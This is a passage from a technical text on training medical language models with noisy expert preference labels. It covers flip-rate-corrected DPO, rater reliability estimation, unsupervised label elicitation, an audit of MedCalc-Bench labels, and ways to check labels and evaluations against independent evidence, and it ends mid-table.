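Let $L$ be the loss for a pair as the rater marked it, $L'$ the loss with the mark reversed, and $e$ the flip rate. The corrected loss is

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L'}{1-2e}.$$

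At a flip rate of 0.20, the corrected loss is about $1.33L - 0.33L'$. Averaged over random flips, it equals the loss that correct marks would have given.

On a single pair, the correction pulls the model harder towards the marked answer, even if the mark is wrong. Ordinary DPO pulls with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the marked preference, and the correction adds $e/(1-2e)$, or 0.33 in this case. If $p$ is only 5%, the pull rises from 0.95 to 1.28.

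The method works because it strengthens the pull of correct labels as well as wrong ones. Suppose the model prefers the truly better answer with probability $q$. The 80% of labels that are correct pull $q$ up with a strength of $1-q+0.33$, and the 20% that are wrong pull it down with a strength of $q+0.33$. The average upward pull is $1-q$, the same as that of a correct label without the adjustment.

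In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and the corrected version 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. Label smoothing, a popular alternative that treats every label as only probably right, scored 0.83. The correction needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as much data as training on clean labels, where $e$ is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

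The correction also assumes that the flip rate is the same everywhere. In the earlier example, the flip rate was 0.60 on apixaban doses for patients over 80 and about 0.16 on everything else, for an average of 0.20. If well-informed raters would always choose the right dose, ordinary DPO would settle at a 40% preference for it on the apixaban questions, matching the share of right marks. The loss corrected for a rate of 0.20 would settle at (0.4 − 0.2)/0.6, or 33%, so the model would do slightly worse on the questions that most need correcting.

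### Estimating the rate for each pair

A natural improvement is to let the flip rate vary. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate it for each pair from the length of the answers, how predictable their text is to the model, and the scores that the model gives them. They put the estimate into the flip formula from the section on approval and train the model to predict the flawed marks. The pull towards the marked answer becomes

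$$\frac{(1-2e)\,p}{(1-2e)\,p + e}\,(1-p).$$

With an estimated flip rate of $e = 0.20$ and $p = 0.05$, the pull is 0.12, about an eighth of its ordinary strength. At $e = 0.50$ the pair has no effect, and above that, training pushes the model against the expert's mark.

In their tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with 40% of marks flipped still predicted the correct preference on 78.9% of test pairs, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO and 66.6% for the best of the other methods. But the team had produced the flips with a simple formula based on features of this kind, and the estimator was given one of them, length. A physician's belief about apixaban has little to do with the length of an answer, so the estimator would need a feature such as the type of question. Even then, it couldn't distinguish a class of questions in which most marks are wrong from one in which the raters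 are right and the model is wrong.

*RE-PO* uses the same flip formula but estimates one reliability for each rater, much like Dawid and Skene's method. If $\eta$ is a rater's reliability, the chance that a mark is right is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

If a rater with 80% reliability marks a preference to which the model gives a 5% probability, $w$ is 17%. Training uses $w$ as the target, and the rater's new reliability is the average $w$ of all their marks. Cao and colleagues added this method to four training methods and raised win rates on a general chat benchmark by up to 7 points. They also proved that it recovers the raters' true reliability if the model already predicts preferences perfectly, but a developer with such a model would have little need for the raters.

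The updating can underrate a good expert. Suppose a specialist's estimated reliability starts at 80%, and she disagrees with the model on 30 of 100 pairs. If the model assigns 95% probability to its own choice on every pair, and those probabilities stay fixed, repeated updates lower the estimate to about 72%, even if she was right on all 30.

Another problem is that these methods may not protect the starting model's knowledge. At the beginning of DPO, every answer scores zero, so $p$ is 0.5 for every pair, even if the model could already give the right apixaban dose. The "model's view" that later discounts a label comes from training on the other labels, though the model's earlier knowledge may help it generalise from them. This is probably why Xu and colleagues needed an initial phase to estimate the flips. In one test with 20% of marks flipped, accuracy was 97–99% with that phase and 77–85%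 without it. *RE-PO* also works with methods that score answers by the model's actual probabilities, which would suit a strong starting model better.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lets the flip rate depend on which answer is really better, which would fit feedback from physicians who wrongly lower doses more often than they wrongly raise them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies weights for individual comparisons.

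### Leaving out the labels altogether

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, go further and have the model label its own training data. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together. It gives a set $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

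The first part is high if the model can predict each label from the others. The second, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without it, the search could give every example the same label, which would make the labels very easy to predict.

There are far too many possible sets to check them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
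2. Pick another example, or return to an old one, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls by $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.

Step 4 lets the search recover from a poor early choice. Even when the team made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. The search took about two to four steps per example, and the team then trained the model on the labels from the search.

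The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models after training on labels from different sources:

| Task | Correct labels | Crowd workers' labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising true and false claims | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
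| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM came within about a point of the correct labels on the three tasks that had them. It beat crowd workers' labels by only 2.5 points, on a task where the standard was itself a majority vote of four people.

The team used the blog task as an example of a skill at which models far surpass people. Five annotators got only about 60% of the test pairs right, and 53.8% of the pairs that supplied training labels. Labels that close to chance contain almost no information, so it isn't surprising that the model did better without them. Labels from physicians who are right 80% of the time contain much more.

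ICM's labels also worked better than labels with the same number of random errors. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that random errors do less damage than a teacher's systematic errors. A likely explanation is that ICM's errors are mostly mistakes the model would make anyway, so training on them doesn't teach it new mistakes, though it can't correct the old ones either.

The team then tried the method on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They had the untuned version label 5,000 preference pairs, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding, where Wen and colleagues suspect that the human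 labels were better. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored both assistants, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more correct answers.

Tests of the reward models show more clearly what people contributed. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 examples labelled by ICM beat one trained on 512 human-labelled examples by 6%. But when both methods had 5,000 examples, human labels did better on average. On two difficult sets of questions, most reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Developers often have only a few hundred labels from specialists, so the comparison with 512 human labels may be closer to their situation. Still, the results with 5,000 suggest that a strong model can learn from human labels if it has enough good ones.

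ICM can't find anything that the model doesn't already represent well. When the team defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance. It would have much the same problem with a hospital's own policy or a guideline published last month. Coherent labels can also be wrong. If a model has learned the mistaken rule that everyone over 80 gets the low dose of apixaban, labels that follow the rule are consistent and easy to predict, so ICM could choose them with complete confidence.

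### When the expert is right and the model is sure

Suppose a specialist recognises a rare disease and the model gives her diagnosis a probability of 5%. The table shows how strongly each method pulls the model towards her answer, with a flip rate of 0.20 and $\alpha = 0.75$. For comparison, the last column uses a probability of 40%. A negative number means training moves the model away from her answer.

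| Method | Model gives her answer 5% | Model gives her answer 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Corrected loss with one known flip rate | 1.28 | 0.93 |
| Flip rate estimated per pair or per rater | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Dropping labels with a loss above 2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| ICM | 0 | 0 |

The numbers would be the same if her label were wrong, because none of these formulas uses evidence about the patient. Of these methods, the corrected loss gives her label the most influence, but it gives the same influence to the label from the physician with the wrong apixaban dose. The methods that protect the model from his error also suppress her correct label.

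It would help if *RE-PO* estimated her reliability separately for her own specialty. If that estimate were 99% instead of 80%, the chance that her label is right would rise from 17% to 84%. But the developer would need enough verified cases in the specialty to justify the estimate, and there are few for rare diseases.

Correct labels that reflect a new guideline are more likely to be kept than those for a rare disease, because there can be hundreds of them. The model can learn the pattern from these labels, and they then no longer look doubtful. But labels that repeat a common mistake can survive in the same way, so filters that rely on the loss tend to keep judgements that are common among the experts, whether or not they are correct.

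The developer can avoid part of this problem by sending confident disagreements to review instead of discarding them. In the example at the start of this section, a panel would review 17.2 of every 100 questions, and the physician is right on 1.6 of them. The panel would have to examine about eleven cases to find one useful correction, which is a poor use of its time.

A second physician can reduce the number of cases that go to the panel. If she is also right 80% of the time, makes her errors independently and answers without seeing the other opinions, she will agree with the first physician on 1.3 of the 1.6 useful corrections and 3.1 of the 15.6 mistakes. The panel sees only 4.4 cases per 100 questions, and the model is wrong in about three in ten of them. If the panel always decides correctly, and the developer still follows the first physician where the model is unsure, accuracy rises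 from 94% to 95.3%. If the physicians shared most of their mistakes, many more of those mistakes would reach the panel.

Grouping the disagreements by the physicians' stated reasons saves more time, because looking up a new guideline or a drug label once can settle a whole group. A single disagreement about a rare disease may take as long to resolve as a whole group, so a developer with a limited budget will tend to leave it for last. The safest course is to keep that case out of training until someone has reviewed it, but to save the specialist's answer.

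## Checking expert labels against evidence and outcomes

When a physician and a model disagree about the apixaban dose for the 82-year-old man, a second physician may just repeat the first one's mistake. The text of the drug label can settle what it recommends, because it stays the same whatever anyone believes about it. A single correction often contains several claims, though, and each may need different evidence:

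| Claim behind the correction to 2.5 mg | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|
| The label recommends the low dose for everyone over 80 | The text of the label |
| His creatinine is above the cut-off | The laboratory report |
| Men like him bleed less on the low dose, with no more strokes | A trial |
| He fears a bleed more than a stroke | The patient |

The physician could be wrong about the label but right about the patient's fears, so it makes sense to check each claim separately. This is possible only if the physician has given reasons.

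### The audit of MedCalc-Bench

Calculations are among the easiest labels to check because the formulas are public and anyone can redo the arithmetic. MedCalc-Bench is a set of calculation questions that researchers use to test and train medical models. The questions apply 55 calculators that physicians use, such as those for estimating kidney function, to 11,100 patient notes from published case reports.

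To produce the labels, GPT-4 extracted the relevant values from each note, and then a script written for the benchmark applied the formula. The LACE score, for example, estimates the risk that a patient will die or return to hospital soon after discharge. A man admitted as an emergency gets 3 points, and his four-day stay adds 4. His other illnesses add 2 points and his two recent emergency visits add another 2, for a total of 11. If GPT-4 misreads the length of his stay, only his label is wrong, but if the script scores emergency admissions incorrectly, the error can affect every emergency patient with a LACE score.

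A Stanford audit, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, concludes that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels in MedCalc-Bench are probably wrong or impossible to compute. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *MedCalc-Bench*, describes its test questions as "manually reviewed".

The Stanford team first used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, to audit the labels. The model checked whether each original answer was correct, using the note, the question and the working behind the answer. The team ran the audit five times on every test question and flagged a label if at least four runs rejected it. This flagged 279 labels, or 26.6%, across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician on the team picked seven of the flagged labels from their own specialty and agreed with the audit on all seven.

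One flagged label concerned a man whose blood was dangerously acidic. The question asked for his anion gap, a measure that helps explain such acidity, corrected for the protein albumin. His sodium was 136, his chloride 101 and his bicarbonate 5, so the uncorrected gap was 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is very high. The note gave no albumin value. GPT-4 had used his haemoglobin, 17.1, in its place, and the usual correction then gave

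$$30 + 2.5 \times (4 - 17.1) = -2.75.$$

No living patient has an albumin of 17.1 g/dL. Training on this label would reward a model for turning one of the clearest warning signs in the note into a meaningless negative number. The correct response is to say that the note doesn't contain enough information.

An auditor that has read the original answer may be biased towards it, so for the next stage the team gave the same model only the note and the question. They told it to look up the current formula, run the calculation in code and answer "unknown" if the note lacked a necessary value. The model again ran five times, and the team accepted an answer if four runs agreed on it, or if three agreed and another came close. This produced new labels for 887 of the 1,047 questions. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5% and another 66 were "unknown", together making up 27.3% of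 the test set. The true share may be higher, because this figure treats the original labels as correct on the 160 questions that got no new label.

Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the 286 disputed questions themselves. The recomputed labels matched their answers 74% of the time (95% confidence interval 60 to 84%), and the original labels matched 20% of the time (11 to 33%).

The 50 questions were those where the old and new labels disagreed most, so the 20% doesn't describe the whole benchmark. In an appendix, the team treats these 50 as representative of all 286 disputed questions, which is hard to reconcile with how they were chosen. The physicians could also make mistakes, and only one worked on each question.

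The physicians accepted the new label on 37 questions and rejected it on 13. If the developer had replaced every disputed label with the model's answer, about a quarter of the replacements in this sample would have been wrong, including some where the original label had been right. When a physician's answer showed that Gemini had misread a scoring rule, the team also corrected the other labels for that rule, including those that no physician had reviewed.

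*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) compared the 55 scripts with the original medical sources and found more than 20 errors. Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone and used language models for much of the checking, but many of the errors are easy to confirm. One script looked for the misspelled "liver_diease", so it never gave any patient the points for liver disease. Another used 0.7 in a kidney formula for men where the correct value is 0.9. For our 82-year-old with a creatinine of 1.1, that would lower his estimated kidney function from about 67 to about 50, which is below the usual cut-off for chronic kidney disease.

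### Training on the old and the new labels

The Stanford team also measured how the wrong labels affect training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the first section. Both runs used the same 4,593 questions in the same order, with the same settings. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recomputed ones.

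| | Correct on the physicians' 50 questions |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.0% |
| After training on the original labels | 38.4% |
| After training on the recomputed labels | 51.9% |

The model trained on the recomputed labels gained 23.9 percentage points, and the copy trained on the original labels gained 10.4, a difference of 13.5 points (95% confidence interval 10.6 to 16.6). The errors in the original labels reduced the gain by more than half. The recomputed labels contain errors too, so the score achievable with fully correct labels is probably higher than 51.9%.

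Some of the 10.4-point gain may come from learning the answer format rather than medicine. A tenth of the reward was for giving the answer in a form the grading software could read, and both copies of the model could learn that from wrong labels as easily as from right ones. An average over 50 questions could also hide a few calculators on which the model got worse. The confidence intervals seem to reflect variation among saved versions of the two copies late in training. If so, they leave out the larger uncertainty from having only 50 questions.

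On all 887 questions with recomputed labels, the model trained on recomputed labels scored 71.4% and the model trained on the original labels scored 62.6%, a gap of 8.7 points. Earlier versions of the paper reported this smaller gap. This comparison covers more questions but uses a weaker standard, because the test labels and the better model's training labels came from the same process and probably share some mistakes. Even so, the gap is much smaller than the share of these test labels that had changed, about a third, so the model trained on the original labels seems to have learned only some of their errors. On three other sets of medical questions, including MedQA, the advantage of training on recomputed labels shrank to about one point.

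The errors in this experiment came from GPT-4 misreading the notes and from mistakes in the benchmark's scripts, not from physicians, who helped to find out which labels were wrong. The study is good evidence of what wrong labels do to a model, but it doesn't show how often physicians' labels are wrong or whether a model would learn their mistakes as easily. A physician who believes that everyone over 80 needs the low dose does make systematic errors, as a faulty script does.

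For questions like these, a developer may not need to train on labels. Krohn-Grimberghe gave GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu, the relevant formula along with each question. Its accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5% without training. The best published result for a model trained on such questions was about 74%, although on a different version of the benchmark. The formulas came from the benchmark's own scripts, so part of the gain may have come from using the same version of each formula as the answer key. Looking up formulas also lets the developer replace a document instead of retraining the model when a formula changes.

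### Biopsies, follow-up and patients' pain

A developer can't look up in a document whether a particular shadow on a scan is cancer, and the best evidence usually comes later. If a biopsy finds cancer, the developer can label the earlier scan as cancer, whatever the radiologist wrote at the time. If the patient has no biopsy but is still free of cancer after a year or two, the developer can label the scan as healthy. A model trained on these labels can learn to recognise cancers that the radiologists missed, because it is no longer trained to match their opinions.

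A study of knee pain suggests how much this can matter. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a standard scale that goes back to research done decades ago on white British patients. Many patients, especially Black patients, report much more pain than their grade would suggest. The usual explanation was that something outside the knee, such as stress, made their pain worse. Emma Pierson and four co-authors took a different approach in a 2021 paper, described in slides from the National Academies. They trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee, without using the radiologists' grades.

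The network learned from 25,049 X-rays of 2,877 American patients, and the team tested it on 1,295 other patients. Pain scores ran up to 100, with lower scores for worse pain. On average, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than the others. The team then compared patients whose knees looked equally bad:

| Measure of how bad the knee looks | Remaining racial gap in pain | Share of the gap accounted for |
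|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network's only input was the X-ray, so the knee must have had visible signs of much of the extra pain that the standard grade leaves out. The share also rose for patients with lower incomes, from 16% to 32%, and for those without a college degree, from 8% to 30%.

A model trained on the radiologists' grades would have accounted for only 9% of the gap, even if it had copied those grades perfectly. Discussion among the radiologists wouldn't have helped much, because they would all have been applying the same scale. Their shared error was revealed only by comparing the grades with an outcome, the patients' pain.

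The choice of patients affected the result, as did the choice of labels. When the team left all Black patients out of the training data, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did. With equally large training sets that included Black patients, it accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

The network still predicted individual patients' pain poorly. Its predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. Nobody knows exactly which features of the knee it used. The team estimated that using its predictions to decide who qualifies for surgery would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify from 11% to 22%, but they couldn't test whether those patients would benefit. The radiologists also had a somewhat different task, which was to grade the condition of the bone rather than predict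 pain, so their grade can be correct and still be a bad measure of pain.

Labels like these are scarce. According to the slides, every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's reading, but X-rays with a record of the patient's pain are much harder to find.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the knee study, the researchers asked every participant about pain. Most hospital records include test results only for patients whom physicians chose to test, so physicians' mistakes affect which outcomes the records include.

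Suppose 200 patients each have a shadow on a lung scan. In half of them the shadow looks like a typical tumour, and in the other half it looks like a scar. Physicians underestimate how often the scar-like shadows are cancer.

| | Looks like a tumour | Looks like a scar |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with cancer | 50 | 20 |
| Patients who have a biopsy | 90 | 10 |
| Cancers that the biopsies find | 48 | 5 |
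| Apparent cancer rate if everyone else counts as healthy | 48% | 5% |
| Apparent cancer rate among patients with a biopsy | 53% | 50% |

The true rate for the scar-like shadows is 20%. If the developer counts untested patients as healthy, the model learns a rate of 5% and repeats the physicians' mistake, even though every positive label comes from a biopsy. If the developer leaves out the untested patients, the rate appears to be 50%, because physicians picked the most worrying cases for biopsy, and the model would raise far too many alarms. In both cases the labels for typical tumours are nearly right, so checking overall accuracy might not reveal the problem.

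Follow-up corrects some of the error. If 12 of the 15 missed cancers are diagnosed within two years, the apparent rate for scar-like shadows rises to 17%. But the developer has to wait two years, and won't learn the outcome for patients who move away or die of something else. A random sample of patients with low-suspicion shadows could have an extra scan after six months, which is easier to justify than a biopsy. If some physicians order biopsies much more readily than others, and patients are assigned to them more or less by chance, the developer can also use the results from those physicians' patients to estimate how many cancers the others miss.

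We also see only what happened under the treatment the patient received. If the 82-year-old takes 2.5 mg and has no stroke, we learn almost nothing about which dose was right, because he would probably have had no stroke on 5 mg either. If the wrong dose doubled the yearly risk of a stroke from 1% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients on each dose to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than the Korean study from the first section had. Outcomes are also hard to compare where physicians choose the dose, because they tend to give the low one to frail patients, who do worse for other reasons.

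For dosing questions, a developer is usually better off relying on trials and the drug label than on individual patients' outcomes. Outcomes make better labels for diagnosis, because a patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test can often detect it.

### Checking claims against documents

Looking up a drug label takes a person a minute or two, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of answers, so several teams have trained models to do the checking. The errors these models can find depend heavily on what they compare the answers with.

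*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) presents MedVAL, a method for training language models to check a medical text against its source, such as a summary against the full report or a translation against the original. The trained models look for invented claims, omissions and misplaced certainty, and grade the risk on four levels from none to high.

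MedVAL needs no physicians' labels for training. One model writes a faithful version of a text and a second version with deliberate errors, whose severity $\delta$ runs from 0 to 1. Another model rates the severity of the errors in both versions without knowing $\delta$. Call its ratings $v$ for the faithful version and $v'$ for the damaged one. Each pair of texts then gets the score

$$1 - \frac{v^2 + (v'-\delta)^2 + (v'-v-\delta)^2}{6},$$

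and the team trains the checker only on pairs with a high score. If the rating model gives the faithful version 0 and the damaged one exactly $\delta$, the score is 1. If it misses a dangerous error completely and rates both versions 0, the score is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. Pairs like that are the ones a strict threshold removes. The filter gets rid of examples in which the writing model failed to insert the error, but it also gets rid of errors that the rating model can't see, so the new checker never practises on them.

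Twelve physicians graded 840 texts to test the method, and their judgement was again the standard. Across ten models, the average F1 score for telling safe texts from unsafe ones rose from 66.2% to 82.8%. (F1 is high only if a checker catches most of the unsafe texts and raises few false alarms.) For the harder task of choosing the exact risk level, the average rose from 36.7% to 51.0%. On a subset that several physicians had graded, the result was statistically no worse than a single physician's.

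This kind of check suits the edited hospital notes from the section on corrections, because it should flag additions such as the morning's potassium result, which the model never received. It can't settle the apixaban dispute if its input is only the patient's question, which doesn't include the dose recommended on the drug label. A developer could add the drug label's text to the input, so that the checker tests against evidence rather than only for consistency with the question.

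*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Med-TIV, a checker that finds the evidence itself. Med-TIV reads a question and a chain of reasoning that leads to an answer. It then searches a collection of medical texts, reads the results, and can search again before deciding whether the chain contains an error. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts. For each round of training, they started with 20,000 chains, half of them correct, and kept only those on which eight attempts by the checker gave mixed results.

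A small Qwen model then wrote up to 32 chains for each question, and the checker's verdicts were used to weight a vote among the answers. Accuracy was 23.5% higher than the Qwen model's own on MedQA and 32.0% higher on the harder MedXpertQA, both in relative terms. A relative gain of 23.5% would take a model from 50% to about 62%. Some of this gain probably came from voting, which often helps even without a checker. A fairer comparison is with earlier checkers that also chose among many chains. Med-TIV matched their accuracy with an eighth as many chains.

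Med-TIV gives one verdict on the whole reasoning chain, but a chain can contain an error and still end in the right answer. A model might correctly recommend 5 mg "because he weighs more than 60 kg", but the same reasoning would give the wrong dose for a heavy man of 82 with a creatinine of 1.8. Right answers with faulty steps seem to be common in medical calculations. In a study that Krohn-Grimberghe cites, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6% when the formula, the values and the arithmetic all had to be right.

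*FaithMed* (2026) rewards a model for each step separately, using criteria from evidence-based medicine. On the apixaban question, it would score the opening step on whether the model asks the right question, and a search on whether the model looks for suitable evidence. After the model finds a text, the criteria are how well it assesses the text and applies it to this patient. The final answer has its own criterion. Each step's reward depends on how it compares with steps from other attempts at a similar point with similar evidence. This makes the feedback precise, but as with GRPO, the model learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score.

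The same approach could help a developer check a physician's reasoning. "He is over 80, so he needs 2.5 mg" contains one true statement and omits one condition, and a checker that has the drug's label should be able to identify both. However, these studies checked only text written by language models, and physicians tend to leave out steps they consider obvious.

### Conflicting rules and shared mistakes

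Even a perfect checker can reach different answers depending on which document it checks against. The Stanford audit found an example with methadone, which physicians convert into an equivalent dose of morphine to judge the risk of an overdose. Older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention multiplied daily doses above 60 mg by 12. The current guidance multiplies by 4.7 and warns that the conversion is unreliable at high doses. For a patient who takes 80 mg a day, the old rule gives an equivalent of 960 mg of morphine and the new one gives 376 mg. Maryland and Utah still published guidance based on the old rule in 2025, so a physician there could give the old answer while following local guidance.

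Other questions turned out to have no single answer because they didn't specify a time. A patient's score may be very different on arrival, on the worst day and at discharge. Adding the missing time to the question is better than choosing one of the answers. It also helps to store the source and its date with every label, for example "376 mg, under the CDC guideline of 2022", so that the developer can find the affected labels when the guideline changes.

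Documents can also lag behind the experts. A cardiologist may know about a trial that came out last month, while the guideline and the checker's collection of texts are both two years old. The checker would then reject the kind of correction that the developer is paying for. If the cardiologist cites a newer source than any in the collection, a person should read that source before anyone discards the answer.

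A checking model can also make the same mistakes as the model being trained. Suppose a checker settles the 26 disagreements between the 90% model and the 80% physician, and is right 90% of the time when it doesn't share the model's error. The 90% model is wrong in 8 of them.

| Model's errors that the checker shares | Accuracy of the final labels |
|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 95.4% |
| 4 of 8 | 91.8% |
| 8 of 8 | 88.2% |

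In the last row, the checker rejects every useful correction and accepts some of the physician's mistakes, so the labels are worse than the model's own answers.

Running the checker several times doesn't solve this. If each of five runs had an independent 10% chance of error, at least four would be wrong on only about one question in 2,000. In the Stanford audit, physicians rejected 13 of the 50 recomputed labels they reviewed. Even if those were the only errors among all 887 labels, the error rate would be about 30 times as high. Ambiguous questions and physicians' mistakes may explain some of the 13, but the team acknowledges that five copies of one model can all misread a scoring rule in the same way.

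Zhang and colleagues argue that a checker without access to documents is more likely to approve wrong reasoning, because it can rely only on its own knowledge. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test for models that check medical reasoning, largely evaluates them without documents. Under its standard instruction, the model marks each step with a plus or a minus, based on medical knowledge and without explanation. A developer who gets a minus from such a checker can't tell whether it is based on the drug label or on a common misconception about the label.

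Search reduces the risk, but a checker can still misread what it finds. The developer can require it to quote the passage that decides the dispute, confirm by an ordinary text search that the passage exists, and have a person read a sample of the quotations. A checker from another company may help a little, although capable models' mistakes have become more similar. The developer can also test the checker on questions that the starting model is known to get wrong. If the checker accepts the model's answers to most of those, its verdicts against the physicians are weak evidence that the physicians are wrong.

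## Testing whether the training did harm

Developers often test the trained model on expert labels held out from training. If the experts make systematic mistakes, the test contains those mistakes too, so a model that has learned them scores higher.

Before training, the 90% model and the 80% physician from the earlier example give the same answer on 74 questions in 100 (72 that both get right and 2 that both get wrong). If the model learns to imitate the physician perfectly, they agree on all 100. A test that uses the physician's labels as its answer key would then show a gain of 26 points, even though the model's true accuracy fell by 10 points.

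Partial imitation misleads in the same way, because every answer that the model changes to match the physician raises its score, whether the change is a correction or a mistake. With $u$ and $v$ again as the shares of the 8 useful corrections and the 18 mistakes that the model adopts, its score on the physician's labels is $74 + 8u + 18v$. Here is that score beside the true accuracies from the section on weak teachers:

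| Corrections adopted | Mistakes adopted | Score on the physician's labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (before training) | 0% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| 60% | 10% | 80.6% | 93.0% |
| 60% | 25% | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| 60% | 40% | 86.0% | 87.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 100.0% | 80.0% |

A developer who chose among the trained versions by their score on the physician's labels would choose the least accurate one.

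The overlap between training and test is usually less obvious than this. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model using rubrics that clinicians had refined. It scored 33.4% on the hard part of HealthBench, which also uses clinicians' rubrics. If the two sets of rubrics share a mistake, learning it would raise the score too, so the result is better evidence that the model does what clinicians expect than that it is more accurate.

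### What the test should contain

The main test set needs answers that don't depend on the experts who gave the feedback, such as those from biopsies, patient follow-up or a panel that has studied the evidence. The questions should be a random sample of what people will ask the model. The training data should not include these questions or any others about the same patients. A published test may need checking before it is used, as the audit of MedCalc-Bench showed.

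The developer should also collect a few hundred new cases on which the starting model and the experts disagree, and have a panel settle them without knowing who gave which answer. Most of the benefit and most of the harm of learning from the experts occur on such cases. In the example, the starting model is right on 18 of 26 disagreements, or 69%. If it adopts 60% of the corrections and 40% of the mistakes, its accuracy on these cases falls to 60%, while its overall accuracy falls by only 2.4 points. The developer can also use the panel's answers to measure $u$ and $v$ directly, and can reuse the answers for every later version. But these cases can't replace the random sample, because training may also change answers on which the model and the experts agreed.

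Results on both sets should be broken down by question type. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on all types of question before training. After training, its accuracy falls to 50% on questions about doses for patients over 80, which make up a tenth of the set, and rises to 94% on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 89.6%, which looks like no change.

In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on preference pairs about medical images. On one test, the model's accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.4% on questions with a fixed choice of answers but fell from 56.2% to 50.8% on open ones, so the average of the two hardly changed.

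Rare conditions and recent guideline changes each need their own test set. A random sample of 2,000 questions may include only a handful about rare conditions. Physicians who learned the old conversion for methadone might teach the model to answer 960 mg of morphine again instead of 376 mg. Pairing each question about a changed guideline with a similar one whose answer hasn't changed can help explain a decline. If the model gets worse only on the changed questions, it has probably gone back to the old rule, but if it gets worse on both, the problem may be its arithmetic. The guideline set can also show a benefit when the experts know a new guideline and the starting model doesn't.

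The wording of the questions also matters. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026), which compared medical image models with the general models behind them, found that minor changes to a prompt could produce large changes in accuracy. If developers test each version of the model with several wordings, they are less likely to mistake an effect of the wording for a change in medical knowledge.

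### A second run without the feedback

Accuracy can fall after training for reasons other than the experts' mistakes. *MedGuideX* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model directly on the text of clinical guidelines lowered its average score on four tests by 9.08%. Guidelines contain some errors, but hardly enough to explain a drop that large.

To isolate the effect of the feedback, the developer can train a second copy of the starting model without it. If the feedback is part of a larger mixture of data, the second run leaves it out. If it is the only data, the second run can use the starting model's own answers to the same questions. Both runs should use the same number of training steps and the same other settings. If both copies fall from 90% to 88%, the feedback probably didn't cause the drop, and better labels won't help. If the copy without feedback rises to 93% and the copy with it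 rises to 91%, the feedback lowered the score by two points, even though the model improved. Scores can vary somewhat between runs on the same data, so it helps to repeat each run a few times.

The starting model still has to be part of the comparison. Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, trained MedGemma, Google's open medical model, to label chest X-rays. The model first imitated reasoning written by Gemini, and then learned by reinforcement from labels taken from radiologists' reports. The abstract describes the second stage as a 23% improvement on X-rays from Stanford and a 19% drop on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Both figures compare the final model with the one after the first stage. Adding the starting model changes the picture:

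| Test set | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
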